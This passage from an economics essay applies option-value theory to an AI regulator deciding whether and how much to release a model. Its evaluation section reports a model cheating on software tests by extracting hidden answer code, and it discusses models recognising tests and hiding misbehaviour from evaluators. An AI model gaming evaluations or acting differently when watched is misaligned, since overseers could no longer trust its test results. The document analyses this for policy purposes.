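The formula also assumes that nobody can withdraw the model. Withdrawing a hosted model may work, so the comparison must include *f*, the probability that the withdrawal fails. Suppose the regulator would learn as much after release as before it, and that a successful withdrawal avoids the whole loss of 600. Releasing now is then worth 50 + 60*q* × (1 − *f*), because the regulator can act on bad news if the withdrawal works. Waiting is still worth 30 + 60*q*, so waiting is best if *q* × *f* is more than one third.

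With open weights, withdrawal almost always fails (*f* is close to 1), so the threshold for *q* stays near one third. If withdrawal fails 60 percent of the time, as it did for the flawed model in the withdrawal example, *q* must exceed 0.56. If it fails less than a third of the time, releasing now is best even if the regulator is certain to detect the danger. As before, *f* is the failure rate for dangerous models, not the average for all models.

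#### What waiting does to the allowance

Example 2 measures benefit and harm, but its choices also use points of the allowance. If a dangerous model has a 3 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in the second period and a safe one has none, releasing now uses 0.3 points in that period. Waiting uses 0.3 × (1 − *q*) points on average, or 0.15 if *q* is one half. If the allowance is scarce, the regulator should also count what it could do with the points it saves, valued as in Example 1. This makes the case for waiting stronger than 60*q* suggests.

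### From quasi-option value to a decision

Quasi-option value compares two ways of waiting. A regulator deciding whether to release now has to compare waiting with releasing. Traeger (2014), in *On option values in environmental and resource economics*, works out the exact relation between these two comparisons. In the terms of the two examples, it is

net value of waiting = quasi-option value + value of waiting without learning − value of acting now.

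Keeping the allowance is worth 60 + 30 − 50 = 40 in Example 2 with perfect detection, and 18 + 52 − 60 = 10 in Example 1. The last two terms together give the loss from delay, which is 20 in Example 2 and 8 in Example 1. Keeping the allowance is worthwhile only if learning is worth more than this loss.

An earlier version, *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013), measures the last two terms against never going ahead with the project, which is worth zero in Example 2. The value of waiting without learning then can't be negative, since the decision-maker can always refuse later. This gives the regulator another shortcut, because waiting is best whenever quasi-option value alone exceeds the value of acting now. In Example 2 with perfect detection, quasi-option value is 60 and acting now is worth 50, so the shortcut works. With *q* at one half, quasi-option value is only 30, so the regulator must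 add the 30 from waiting without learning to find that waiting is worth 60, still more than the 50 from acting now.

The net value of waiting is essentially what the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck call option value in their work on business investment, with two differences. Their option value is never negative, because a firm that would lose by waiting invests now. They also measure the gain from waiting against the better of investing now and never investing. If the model in Example 2 had a 20 percent chance of being dangerous, releasing it now would be worth minus 20 and waiting with perfect detection would be worth 80. The net value of waiting would be 100, but the Dixit–Pindyck value would be 80, because the regulator could avoid the loss of 20 by refusing the release.

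Fisher argued in 1997 that the two concepts were formally equivalent. In his proof, he subtracted one maximum from another and cancelled the value of acting now, which appears in both. This is valid only if, even without learning, waiting is at least as good as acting now. In Example 2, acting now is worth 50 and waiting without learning only 30, so the proof does not apply, and the two values are 60 and 40. Mensink and Requate published a correction in 2005, and Fisher conceded that the concepts are equal only in special cases, according to *Dixit-Pindyck and Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry Option Concepts in a Finance Framework* (2015).

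That paper also reworks Dixit and Pindyck's best-known example, a factory that costs 1,600 and makes one widget a year. Widgets sell for 200 now, and from next year they will sell for either 300 or 100 forever, with equal probability. At 10 percent interest, building now is worth 600. Committing now to build next year is worth 545. Waiting to see next year's price before deciding whether to build is worth 773. Quasi-option value is therefore about 227, and the net value of waiting is about 173.

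The difference affects how much to pay for a test. Fisher and Hanemann suggest that analysts could estimate quasi-option value by asking decision-makers what they would pay for the information, assuming they keep the choice open now. In Example 2 with perfect detection, the answer would be 60. But a regulator still free to approve today should pay at most 40, because without the test it would release now and get 50. If *q* were below one third, it should pay nothing, since releasing now would be better than waiting for the result.

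Studies use the term "quasi-option value" for different quantities. Traeger's quasi-option value in Example 2 is 60. The OECD chapter uses the term for the value of waiting minus the better of the two immediate commitments, which in this example is 90 − 50 = 40. Readers who find a quasi-option value in an official document therefore need to check which alternative was subtracted.

### Two common errors

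Both errors lead to the same wrong decision if *q* is one quarter in Example 2. Waiting with learning is then worth 30 + 15 = 45 and releasing now is worth 50, so the regulator should release now.

One error is to count quasi-option value twice. Suppose an analyst correctly calculates that waiting is worth 45, allowing for the regulator's later choice. That figure already includes a quasi-option value of 15. If the analyst adds another 15 because the choice is irreversible, waiting appears to be worth 60, and the regulator refuses a release it should have approved.

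Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value: Some Misconceptions Dispelled*, explain that quasi-option value isn't a separate kind of benefit if the analyst has properly allowed for future information. Freeman and colleagues go further in a textbook quoted in the OECD chapter, saying that a decision-maker who already knows the best sequence of choices has no reason to calculate quasi-option value.

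Quasi-option value can be used to correct a calculation that ignores learning. *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments* (Graham-Tomasi 1985) describes it as a "shadow tax" on development, equal to the expected loss from wanting to undo the step and being unable to. In Example 2, there is a probability of 0.1 × *q* that the regulator would discover it wanted to undo the release, and the loss would then be 600, so the tax is 60*q*. If *q* is one quarter, the tax lowers the value of releasing now from 50 to 35. This is still more than the 30 from waiting without learning, so the regulator is right to approve. If *q* is one half, the tax lowers the value to 20, and the regulator is right to wait. The analyst can correct either the value of releasing or the value of waiting, but correcting both would count the benefit of learning twice.

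The other error is to treat a positive quasi-option value as proof that waiting is best. In Example 2, quasi-option value is positive whenever there is any chance of detection, even 1 percent. With *q* at one quarter, it is 15, but delay costs 20, so the net value of waiting is minus 5. In one of Traeger's examples, a project costs 1 and returns either 4 or nothing, with equal probability. Going ahead now is worth 1. If a benefit a year from now is worth 90 percent of the same benefit today, waiting to learn the result is worth 1.35, so waiting is better. If it is worth only 60 percent, waiting is worth 0.9, so going ahead is better, even though quasi-option value is still 0.3.

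Economists have also confused the two values. Freeman wrote an article disputing that quasi-option value is always positive. In a 1985 reply, Fisher and Hanemann showed that he had instead calculated the net benefit of preservation, which can be negative. They also quoted a passage showing that Arrow and Fisher had from the start rejected the stronger claim that this net benefit is always positive. Arrow and Fisher wrote that irreversibility reduces the benefits of an action, "which are then balanced against costs in the usual way".

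Economists still disagree about which value is more useful. The 2015 paper finds that quasi-option value is of limited use in applied work compared with the Dixit–Pindyck value. Traeger agrees that the Dixit–Pindyck value is probably the simplest basis for a decision, but thinks that quasi-option value, together with the value of waiting without learning, shows the trade-offs better. For a release decision, reporting the parts separately shows a regulator how much of its case for waiting depends on a test that may never find anything. In Example 2 with perfect detection, waiting is worth 90, and 60 of that depends on the test. A regulator can't see this from the net value of 40 alone.

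## Estimating what waiting would teach

In Example 2, the regulator should wait only if the detection probability *q* is above one third, so it needs to estimate *q*. Learning has value only if it could change the regulator's decision, so knowing that it will learn something in a year doesn't help it estimate *q*.

### Information that changes no decision

In Example 2, where the gain is 100 and the loss is 600, releasing in the second period is worthwhile on average if the chance of danger is below one in seven, or about 14 percent. Information is useful for the later decision only if it could move the regulator's estimate of that chance across this threshold.

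At the original 10 percent, the regulator would approve the release later without any news, so even a weak test has some value.

Suppose instead that the chance of danger is 20 percent. Releasing now is then worth −20, as before, so the regulator refuses. Releasing later without having learned anything is worth 80 − 120 = −40, so it would refuse then too. If a test finds the danger, it only confirms that refusal. A clean result could change the decision, but only if it is convincing enough to bring the 20 percent below 14. If the regulator approves after a clean result, waiting is worth

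80 − 0.2 × (1 − *q*) × 600 = 120*q* − 40,

which is positive only if *q* is above one third. With a weaker test, the regulator would refuse whatever the result, and learning is worth nothing.

| *q* | Belief after a clean result, starting from 10% | Value of learning | Belief after a clean result, starting from 20% | Value of learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 7.7% | 15 | 15.8% | 0 |
| 0.50 | 5.3% | 30 | 11.1% | 20 |
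| 0.80 | 2.2% | 48 | 4.8% | 56 |
| 1.00 | 0% | 60 | 0% | 80 |

One third matters in both cases by coincidence. It is the point where learning outweighs the loss from delay if we start from 10 percent, and where learning begins to have any value if we start from 20 percent.

Two officials can therefore agree on how good a test is and still reasonably disagree about whether to run it, because a weak test is of some use to an official inclined to approve but of no use to one inclined to refuse. Tests that are worthless alone can also be worth running together. Two tests that each catch a quarter of dangerous models, and miss them for unrelated reasons, together catch 44 percent. Starting from 20 percent, the pair is worth 12.5.

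### A model in which time alone teaches

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) applies the argument for waiting to AI. In its model, every sector of an economy can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses, in which case the sectors using it suffer damage and some can't switch back.

Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. Let μ be the probability that one is, and λ the rate at which it would then arrive. With λ at 0.05 a year, a disaster that is coming takes 20 years on average. As long as none has happened, μ falls at the rate

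λμ(1 − μ).

This is Bayes' rule applied moment by moment. A quiet year is slightly more likely if no disaster is coming, so each one makes people slightly more optimistic. Beliefs change slowly when μ is close to 0 or 1, because people are already nearly sure.

Learning is also slow at intermediate values. If μ starts at 20 percent and λ is 0.05, μ falls to 19.8 percent after three quiet months, 13 percent after ten quiet years, and 8 percent after twenty.

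The regulator can calculate *q* from λ, since the chance that a coming disaster becomes apparent within *t* years is 1 − e^(−λ*t*). If λ is 0.05, that chance is about 5 percent in one year. Reaching the one third that Example 2 requires would take eight years, or one year if λ were about 0.4. Acemoglu and Lensman chose 0.05 as an illustration, not from measurement. But unless the true rate is several times higher, a regulator that waits a year and runs no tests will learn too little to justify the delay.

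#### When a sector should switch

A sector should adopt the new technology when its gain from doing so exceeds the expected irreversible loss. Acemoglu and Lensman write *Q* for the quality of a technology and *g* for its growth rate, with O for old and N for new. The sector's output is *Q*ₒ with the old technology and α*Q*ₙ with the new one. After a disaster, the new technology does damage of δ*Q*ₙ a year. The probability that the sector can't switch back is η, and ρ is the rate at which people discount the future. Rearranged slightly, the condition is

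α*Q*ₙ − *Q*ₒ > μλη × [*Q*ₒ/(ρ − *g*ₒ) + (δ − α)*Q*ₙ/(ρ − *g*ₙ)].

The left side is this year's gain. On the right, μλ is the chance per year that the disaster arrives, and η is the chance that the sector is then stuck. A stuck sector loses the amount in the bracket, which is everything it would have produced with the old technology plus all future damage in excess of the new technology's output. Dividing by ρ − *g* gives the present value of a stream that grows forever.

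In their numerical example, the old technology grows at 2 percent a year and the discount rate is 4 percent. The two technologies start equally good (α is 1). Half of all sectors would be stuck after a disaster, and damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. They start μ at 20 percent, twice the median estimate of existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to include lesser disasters.

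Suppose the new technology grows at 2.6 percent. After 20 years, it is about 13 percent better than the old one, so switching gains 0.13 years' worth of old output every year. The chance of a disaster that leaves the sector stuck is about 0.21 percent a year. In a sector with the lowest damage, a stuck sector loses 50 years' worth of output. The expected loss is then 0.105 years' worth a year, which is less than the gain, so the sector should switch. If damage is twice output, a stuck sector loses about 130 years' worth. The expected loss rises to 0.27, which is more than the gain, so the sector should wait.

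Adoption is gradual because sectors differ in how much damage they risk. As μ falls and the new technology improves relative to the old one, sectors with higher and higher potential damage adopt it. Adoption also tends to speed up because expected damage is proportional to μ, so when μ halves, a sector can accept roughly twice the potential damage.

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn at the same speed however many sectors have adopted the technology, even though the paper says that gradual adoption "enables greater learning". Gradual adoption helps in the model because it leaves fewer sectors stuck with the technology if the disaster comes.

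#### Why faster growth can mean slower adoption

Surprisingly, faster improvement in a technology can justify adopting it more slowly. The condition gives the following dates for the two growth rates in the example.

| | New technology grows at 2.6% | New technology grows at 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| First sectors switch | Year 18 | Year 9 |
| Half have switched | Year 35 | Year 48 |
| All have switched | Year 43 | Year 59 |

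(The article rounds the last row to about 40 and almost 60 years.) Adoption of the faster-improving technology begins sooner because it overtakes the old one sooner. But damage grows with the technology's quality, so a stuck sector's losses grow faster too. Permanent damage that starts at one unit a year has a present value of about 71 units at 2.6 percent growth and 500 at 3.8 percent. The benefits also lie further in the future, so a short delay sacrifices little in comparison. As the growth rate approaches the discount rate, the best level of adoption falls to zero.

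This depends on the assumption that damage grows with quality. In the article's *Online Appendix* (2024), Acemoglu and Lensman assume instead that damage has a fixed size. Faster growth then speeds up adoption, and adoption is much quicker overall. Faster growth also speeds up adoption in sectors where the damage is smaller than the new technology's output. They defend their main assumption by pointing out that better language skills make disinformation more harmful. For a catastrophe such as loss of control, greater capability may affect the probability of the loss more than its size, but the model doesn't let the probability depend on capability.

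An earlier working paper with the same title, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), uses the same numerical example but reverses one condition. In the working paper, adoption speeds up if the new technology's growth advantage is above a certain level, rather than below it as in the published 2024 article. Because that level rises without limit over time, the published condition implies that adoption always speeds up eventually. Readers should use the 2024 version.

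The figures of 40 and 60 years should not be taken as estimates for AI. The new technology in the example starts no better than the old one and gains on it by 0.6 or 1.8 percent a year, so in the first years even a small risk outweighs the benefit. A technology with large immediate benefits would spread sooner. The authors also stress that the values that determine the best path are hugely uncertain.

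Acemoglu and Lensman are more confident about which way companies err. A company faces the same condition but counts only the damage it suffers itself, so it adopts too early. A uniform tax can delay adoption, but it can't change which sectors go first, and those may be the most dangerous ones. They show that a regulator can improve on this by letting low-damage sectors choose freely and barring the others until a set date.

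### Is silence good news if nobody is exposed?

In this model, a year without bad news lowers the estimated risk by the same amount whether every sector uses the technology or none does. Acemoglu and Lensman assume this for simplicity, and they consider it reasonable because people can gradually recognize many misuses without widespread adoption. The economist Joshua Gans objects that people must adopt the technology to learn about its misuses.

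The assumption is plausible for dangers that outsiders can study or that similar products have already revealed. If chatbots harm learning in one country's schools, other countries can find out without using chatbots in their own. The assumption is much less plausible for a hidden flaw that appears only when a model has real tasks and real access. If such a model sits unused on a company's servers, nothing will go wrong whether or not it is flawed, so the regulator learns nothing from the absence of incidents.

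A small change to the belief formula shows the difference. Suppose the danger becomes apparent at the rate λ*x* instead of λ, where *x* is the level of exposure, from 0 for none to 1 for full use. With full exposure, ten quiet years lower the 20 percent estimate to 13 percent. With 1 percent exposure, they lower it to 19.9 percent, and with no exposure it stays at 20 percent however long the regulator waits.

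People learn little even from full exposure if they watch only for the catastrophe itself, since even a dangerous model will probably not cause one. Near misses and deliberate tests are more informative because a dangerous model is much more likely to have a near miss or fail a test than to cause a catastrophe. The regulator therefore has to estimate *q* mainly from what people will do during the wait. The length of the wait matters mostly because it limits what they have time to do.

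### How fast decisive evidence arrives

A good test of AI danger can take most of a year and still not settle the question. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) ran a randomized trial on one of the most serious worries about AI, that it could help untrained people make a virus. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, access to a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions between June 26 and August 22, 2025. About half could use the internet but not AI. The others could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety classifiers switched off.

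The participants worked alone on tasks that stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was whether they completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2 percent), as did 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent), a difference well within what chance could produce.

The other results, however, weakly suggest that AI helped. People with AI did better on four of the five individual tasks, though the differences were not statistically significant, and they got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in a statistical model. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by about 1.4, with a 95 percent range of 0.74 to 2.62, which includes both a small hindrance and more than a doubling.

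This study was large and careful by the standards of the field, but so few people in either group finished that it could easily have missed a real danger on its main measure. Suppose a model counts as dangerous if it doubles a novice's chance of completing the core tasks, from 6.6 to 13.2 percent. A trial of this size would then have less than a one-in-three chance of finding a statistically significant difference on that measure. A regulator that relied on that measure alone would have a *q* below the threshold in Example 2. The intermediate steps are more sensitive, but a novice can get further through them and still fail to make a virus.

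The results were also old by the time Hong and colleagues published them in February 2026, almost eight months after the first session and six months after the last. A regulator could arrange with the researchers to see such results sooner, but a three-month wait would leave only a few weeks for recruiting people and analyzing the data.

The age of the result matters more because the result was reassuring. If AI had clearly helped novices in the summer of 2025, the regulator could have assumed that later, more capable models would help them at least as much. But the trial found no clear effect, and a 2026 model may succeed where the earlier ones failed. Participants struggled with molecular cloning because the models often gave them wrong sequences and reagents, and better models may not have this weakness. No comparable trial with 2026 models is known.

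#### When the score depends on how to count cheating

Tests that need no human participants are faster, but models can cheat on them. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks and reported the results in June. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

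| How METR treated the cheating | Time horizon | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can measure reliably |

METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. If a regulator had promised to refuse any model with a time horizon above 40 hours, its decision on Sol would depend on how the evaluator chose to score the cheating.

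METR judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. But it based this judgment on other test scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. METR also worked under a confidentiality agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve the text, although METR says this review did not change its conclusions.

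A clean result from a future model may be even harder to interpret. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved openly, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch worse tendencies. If later models show much less misbehavior, METR might become more worried, since the models may have learned to avoid detection. It adds that a traditional pre-release evaluation can't rule this out, because doing so would require deep access to the company's internal systems.

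The test in the opening example shows how much this could matter. It catches 80 percent of flawed models, and a pass lowers the chance of a flaw from 10 percent to 2.4 percent. If half of the flawed models that would have failed can recognize the test and behave well during it, the test catches only 40 percent. A pass should then lower the chance of a flaw only to 6.9 percent. The regulator would see the same pass in both cases, so it needs to know how easily a model could recognize the test before deciding how far to trust the result.

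### Will time settle the disagreement?

Studies of forecasters give little support for the hope that opinion on AI risk will converge while a regulator waits. The Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament in which AI experts put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent on average. Superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, put it at 0.38 percent. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), the two groups converged little even after extensive debate.

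The institute then ran a smaller, more intensive exercise with 22 people, described by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, and the skeptical group put it at 0.12 percent. The participants worked together to find cruxes, meaning questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their beliefs the most. The peer-reviewed version was published in 2025 as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*.

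Even people who agree on how to read the evidence may not converge. Suppose both groups see a warning sign and agree that it is ten times as likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming as if one is not. By Bayes' rule, the concerned group should raise its estimate of the risk from 20 to 71 percent and the skeptics should raise theirs from 0.12 to 1.2 percent, so the gap between them grows from 20 points to 70. An equally strong reassuring sign would lower the concerned group's estimate to 2.4 percent and the skeptics' to about 0.01 percent. If the decision-maker will accept a risk of at most 1 percent, only the skeptics' decision would change, and only after the warning.

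New facts about what AI can do may not help much either. You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a secondary source, reports that a September 2025 follow-up found both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 9.7 percent probability to test results that AI systems then achieved. This is a good reason to trust their capability forecasts less. But both groups had already agreed that powerful AI was about 90 percent likely by 2100, so their disagreement about extinction must come largely from what they expect to happen once it exists.

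These studies are better evidence of how argument changes people's minds than of how experience does. Participants debated for a limited time, before most of the facts that could prove one side wrong were available. The 22 people in the smaller study were also chosen because they disagreed. A serious incident could still change many minds quickly. But a regulator that expects a year of general progress to produce agreement is expecting something that hasn't happened in the studies so far.

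The Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab* files record what each participant would believe if a given crux turned out one way or the other. A regulator can usefully do the same before it agrees to wait, by writing down what it would decide after each possible result.

### How to state *q*

An estimate of *q* should name four things:

1. **The test.** The regulator should say who will run it, on which version of the model, and what result would lead to a refusal. "Further safety research" is too vague to have a detection probability.
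2. **The date.** What counts is the day when the regulator will have the result, and the chance that this comes before the later decision.
3. **The chance of catching a dangerous model.** This has to be the rate for dangerous models, including those that recognize the test, and not the rate for all models. The best evidence is a trial on models in which researchers have planted a flaw on purpose, although a real flaw may be harder to find.
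4. **Whether the result will still apply.** By the time of the decision, the company may have trained the model further or replaced it.

METR's evaluation of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, is an example of the fourth point. METR had previously found that small improvements on GPT-5 were unlikely to create certain serious risks. It extended this finding to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max because it saw no important changes in the model's architecture, its training incentives or what it could access and do. It also measured the model's time horizon at about 2 hours 42 minutes and judged the improvement incremental. A regulator can set conditions like these in advance and require a new test if the company breaks any of them.

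The regulator gets *q* by multiplying the last three items, each estimated assuming that the model is dangerous and that the earlier items have gone well. Suppose the result has a 90 percent chance of arriving in time, the test catches 60 percent of dangerous models, and the result has an 80 percent chance of still applying. Then *q* is 0.9 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 0.43. In Example 2, waiting is worth 30 + 60 × 0.43, or about 56, and releasing now is worth 50, so the regulator should wait.

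If the company plans to retrain the model before the decision, the chance that the test result still applies might fall to 50 percent. Then *q* is 0.27 and waiting is worth only 46, so on these numbers the regulator should release now. The regulator could also make the company promise not to change the model after the test, which would make the result certain to apply and raise *q* to 0.54.

If nobody can name a test, the regulator should set *q* close to zero and decide on its present estimate of the danger.

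## Checking whether the prospect of learning really favours using less now

A regulator that has estimated *q* can decide between approving a release and waiting. If it can also approve part of a release, such as access for a tenth of the company's customers, it has to choose how much of the allowance to use now. The 1974 result holds if the choice is all or nothing, or if every benefit and harm is proportional to the amount used, because the best amount is then either nothing or everything. Otherwise, expecting to learn more can make it best to use more of the allowance now.

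If a single copy of a model is enough to cause a catastrophe, giving the weights to ten research groups may be nearly as risky as publishing them. The regulator should treat that choice as all or nothing, even though the release looks partial. The rest of this section covers releases whose risk grows with their size.

### Epstein's test

In 1980, the economist Larry Epstein published a test for whether learning favors a smaller or a larger commitment today. Let *x* be the fraction of the allowance that the regulator uses now, and *B*(*x*) the benefit in the first period. Information then arrives, the regulator updates its belief, and it makes its later decision. Let *J*(*x*, belief) be the best later value it can expect after using *x*, given that belief. The regulator chooses *x* to make

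*B*(*x*) + E[*J*(*x*, belief)]

as large as possible, where E averages over the beliefs it might hold once the information is in.

The slope of *J* in *x* is how much the best later value changes when the regulator uses slightly more now. At the best *x* between 0 and 1, the extra benefit today equals the average loss later. If better information makes the average slope more negative, using more of the allowance now causes a larger loss later, so the best *x* falls.

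Better information affects the average slope because it spreads out the possible beliefs. The test in the opening example moves the belief that the model is flawed from 10 percent to either 2.4 or 47 percent, while the average stays at 10. Spreading out a function's inputs around the same average lowers its average output if the function is concave (its graph bends downward), raises it if the function is convex (its graph bends upward), and leaves it unchanged if the graph is a straight line.

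This gives Epstein's test, in the form stated by Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*:

- If the slope of *J* in *x* is concave in beliefs, better information lowers the best *x* or leaves it unchanged.
- If the slope is convex in beliefs, better information raises the best *x* or leaves it unchanged.

If the slope is concave over some beliefs and convex over others, the test is inconclusive, and the prospect of learning may favour using either more or less now. The test also assumes that *J* itself is concave in *x*, and that the information arrives regardless of how much the regulator uses.

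One source of information counts as "better" than another here only if it is more informative in the sense of Mäler (2002), *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, which requires it to be at least as valuable to every decision-maker, whatever the payoffs and the first choice. A safety test that catches more dangerous models meets this requirement if it raises no more false alarms, but may not if it also fails many more safe models.

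### When later use can only grow

Suppose that giving a fraction *x* of customers access uses a fraction *x* of the allowance, and that the second-period figures from Example 2 scale in proportion to access. At full use, a safe model produces a gain of 100 in the second period and a dangerous one produces a loss of 600. The regulator can extend access later but can't withdraw it.

Let *m* be the expected second-period payoff from full use, given what the regulator then believes. If *m* is positive, the regulator will extend access to everyone next year, so the amount it approved this year makes no difference to the later value, and the slope is zero. If *m* is negative, the regulator would like to withdraw the access it has already given. It can't, so each unit of early use costs it the loss *m*. The slope is therefore

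min(*m*, 0),

the smaller of *m* and zero. Because *m* is an average, its graph is a straight line in beliefs. Cutting the line off at zero bends it downward, so the slope is concave and learning lowers the best *x*.

To see by how much, suppose the customers who gain most get access first, so the first-period benefit is 80*x* − 40*x*². Extra access then adds benefit at a rate of 80 − 80*x*. The chance of danger is still 10 percent.

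| What the regulator will learn before next year | Average slope of *J* | Best *x* now |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 |
| The result of the test in the opening example | −39 | 0.51 |
| Whether the model is dangerous, for certain | −60 | 0.25 |

If no information is coming, *m* is 30 and the slope is zero, so the regulator approves full access. With the test, there is a 17 percent chance of a failed result, after which full use would lose about 229 on average. Multiplying that loss by its probability gives the −39.

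Mäler shows that the prospect of learning still lowers early use when payoffs aren't proportional to scale, if each additional unit brings less benefit than the last and early use affects the later period only by setting a minimum for later use.

#### If the regulator can withdraw the model

A chance of successful withdrawal weakens this effect but doesn't reverse it. If trying to withdraw causes no loss in itself and fails with probability *f*, the slope is *f* × min(*m*, 0), which is still concave. With perfect information, the best *x* is 1 − 0.75*f*, or 0.55 if withdrawal fails 60 percent of the time. Mäler proves more generally that the best early use falls as the probability of irreversibility rises.

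A costly withdrawal can reverse the effect. Suppose that withdrawal always works but costs 50 at full use, because customers have come to depend on the model. The regulator then never loses more than 50 on early use, so the slope is *m* only when *m* lies between −50 and 0. Its graph has one bend upward and one bend downward, and Epstein's test gives no answer. The result depends on how worried the regulator was at the start:

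| Chance that the model is dangerous | Slope without learning | Slope with perfect information | Best *x* now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | −5 | Falls from 1 to 0.94 |
| 20% | −40 | −10 | Rises from 0.5 to 0.88 |

In the second row, a regulator that learns nothing expects to lose 40 by leaving the model in use and 50 by withdrawing it, so it leaves the model in use. A regulator that learns whether the model is dangerous withdraws it only if it is. The expected loss from early use is then much smaller, so the regulator can allow more of it. Mäler also finds that no general result holds once people can restore a damaged resource at a cost.

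A hosted model that a company can withdraw at a known and bearable cost may therefore deserve a larger first release if good information is coming. This doesn't apply to open weights, because the company can't recall the copies however much it spends.

### When the remainder will be used whatever happens

Some budgets are sure to run out. If an unused allowance lapses in December, officials may approve whatever is waiting for approval in November, good or bad. Suppose that using the full allowance later would be worth *m* on average. After using *x* now, the regulator will use the remaining 1 − *x* later, so

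*J* = *m* × (1 − *x*),

and the slope is −*m*. This is a straight line in beliefs, so learning has no effect on the best *x*. If later use turns out to be worth 100 with probability 0.4 and 20 with probability 0.6, the average slope is −52 whether or not the regulator finds out which.

In Example 1, the regulator was also going to use its whole remaining allowance next year, but it could choose which model to use it on. Each unit it kept was worth the larger of 50 and *m*, which averages 52 without learning and 70 with it, so learning favoured keeping the allowance. Learning has no effect only if the regulator has fixed both how much it will use later and what it will use it on.

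### When later safeguards can offset the harm

Here the regulator can't take back early use, but it can do something about the consequences. After Anthropic withdrew Fable 5, for instance, it trained a new classifier and put the model back into service. Let *y* be the amount of safeguards that the regulator adds in the second period, after it has learned how dangerous the model is. The harm is then

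*m*(*x* − *y*)²/2,

where *m* now measures how harmful each level of unprotected use is. The safeguards cost *y*²/2, so each addition costs more than the one before.

The regulator should add safeguards until one more unit would cost as much as the harm it prevents. This happens when *y* = *m*(*x* − *y*), which gives *y* = *mx*/(1 + *m*). Putting that back into the two formulas, the harm and the cost of the safeguards together come to

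*x*² × *m*/(2(1 + *m*)),

and using slightly more at the start adds *x* × *m*/(1 + *m*) to this total.

Suppose that *m* is 0 or 2 with equal chance. A regulator that learns nothing plans for the average of 1, so the marginal harm of early use is 0.5*x*. If it learns *m*, the marginal harm is zero when *m* is 0 and 0.67*x* when *m* is 2, which averages 0.33*x*. The slope of *J* is minus the marginal harm, and it is convex in beliefs. Learning lowers the expected marginal harm of early use, so the best *x* rises.

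If each unit of early use brings the same benefit, the best *x* rises by half, for example from 0.4 to 0.6 when the benefit is 0.2 per unit. The harm remaining after safeguards averages 0.02 in both cases, despite the higher early use. The better-informed regulator adds no safeguards when they aren't needed and twice the uninformed regulator's amount when they are.

This is the strongest formal argument against treating future knowledge as a reason for restraint, but it depends on how well the safeguards work. The table shows the same example with a limit on *y*.

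| Most that safeguards can offset | Effect of learning on the best early use |
|---|---|
| No limit | +50% |
| Half of early use | +33% |
| A quarter of early use | +5% |
| Nothing | No change |

The formula also assumes that all the harm comes after the safeguards are in place. Suppose early use also does harm before then, adding 0.5*x* to the marginal harm whatever the regulator learns. The best early use then rises by only 20 percent. For a catastrophe such as permanent loss of control, the relevant limit may be close to zero, because better safeguards in month nine can't help if the company lost control of the model in month four.

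### What would the information be worth after a large release?

Concavity in beliefs is awkward to check in a real decision. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, a paper from the research institute Resources for the Future, gives an easier condition: the irreversibility effect holds if information is worth more to a decision-maker who has kept more flexibility. Fisher and Hanemann (1986), in *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, use the same comparison for a yes-or-no choice. They correct a calculation that ignores learning by adding the difference between the information's value after one choice and its value after the other.

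The regulator can apply this by asking what it would pay for the safety test if it had used very little of the allowance, and what it would pay if it had used a great deal. If the answer falls as use rises, learning favors using less now. If it rises, learning favors using more. In the three main cases, perfect information is worth the following amounts, each in the units of its own example:

| Situation | Value of perfect information after using *x* | Effect of learning on the best *x* |
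|---|---|---|
| Later use can only grow | 60 × (1 − *x*) | Lowers it |
| The regulator will use the remainder anyway | 0 | None |
| Later safeguards can offset harm | *x*²/12 | Raises it |

In the first case, information helps the regulator decide whether to give access to the remaining customers, so the information is worth nothing once everyone has access. In the third, it helps the regulator repair the effects of early use, so it is worth more when there is more to repair. Most releases involve some of both. A hosted model with a tenth of its potential customers has a large expansion ahead and little to repair, so the first effect will usually be stronger.

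### Climate policy as a test of the theory

Climate policy was the first large problem to which economists applied these conditions. By the 1990s, some argued that the prospect of better information was a reason to cut greenhouse gas emissions more sharply now, since the gases are hard to remove from the air. Kolstad (1996), in *Fundamental irreversibilities in stock externalities*, pointed out a second irreversibility that favours smaller cuts. A country that builds expensive pollution controls can't get the money back if climate damage turns out to be small. It may therefore be right to emit less than it otherwise would, to avoid lasting damage, or to invest less in controls, to avoid wasted equipment, depending on which effect is stronger.

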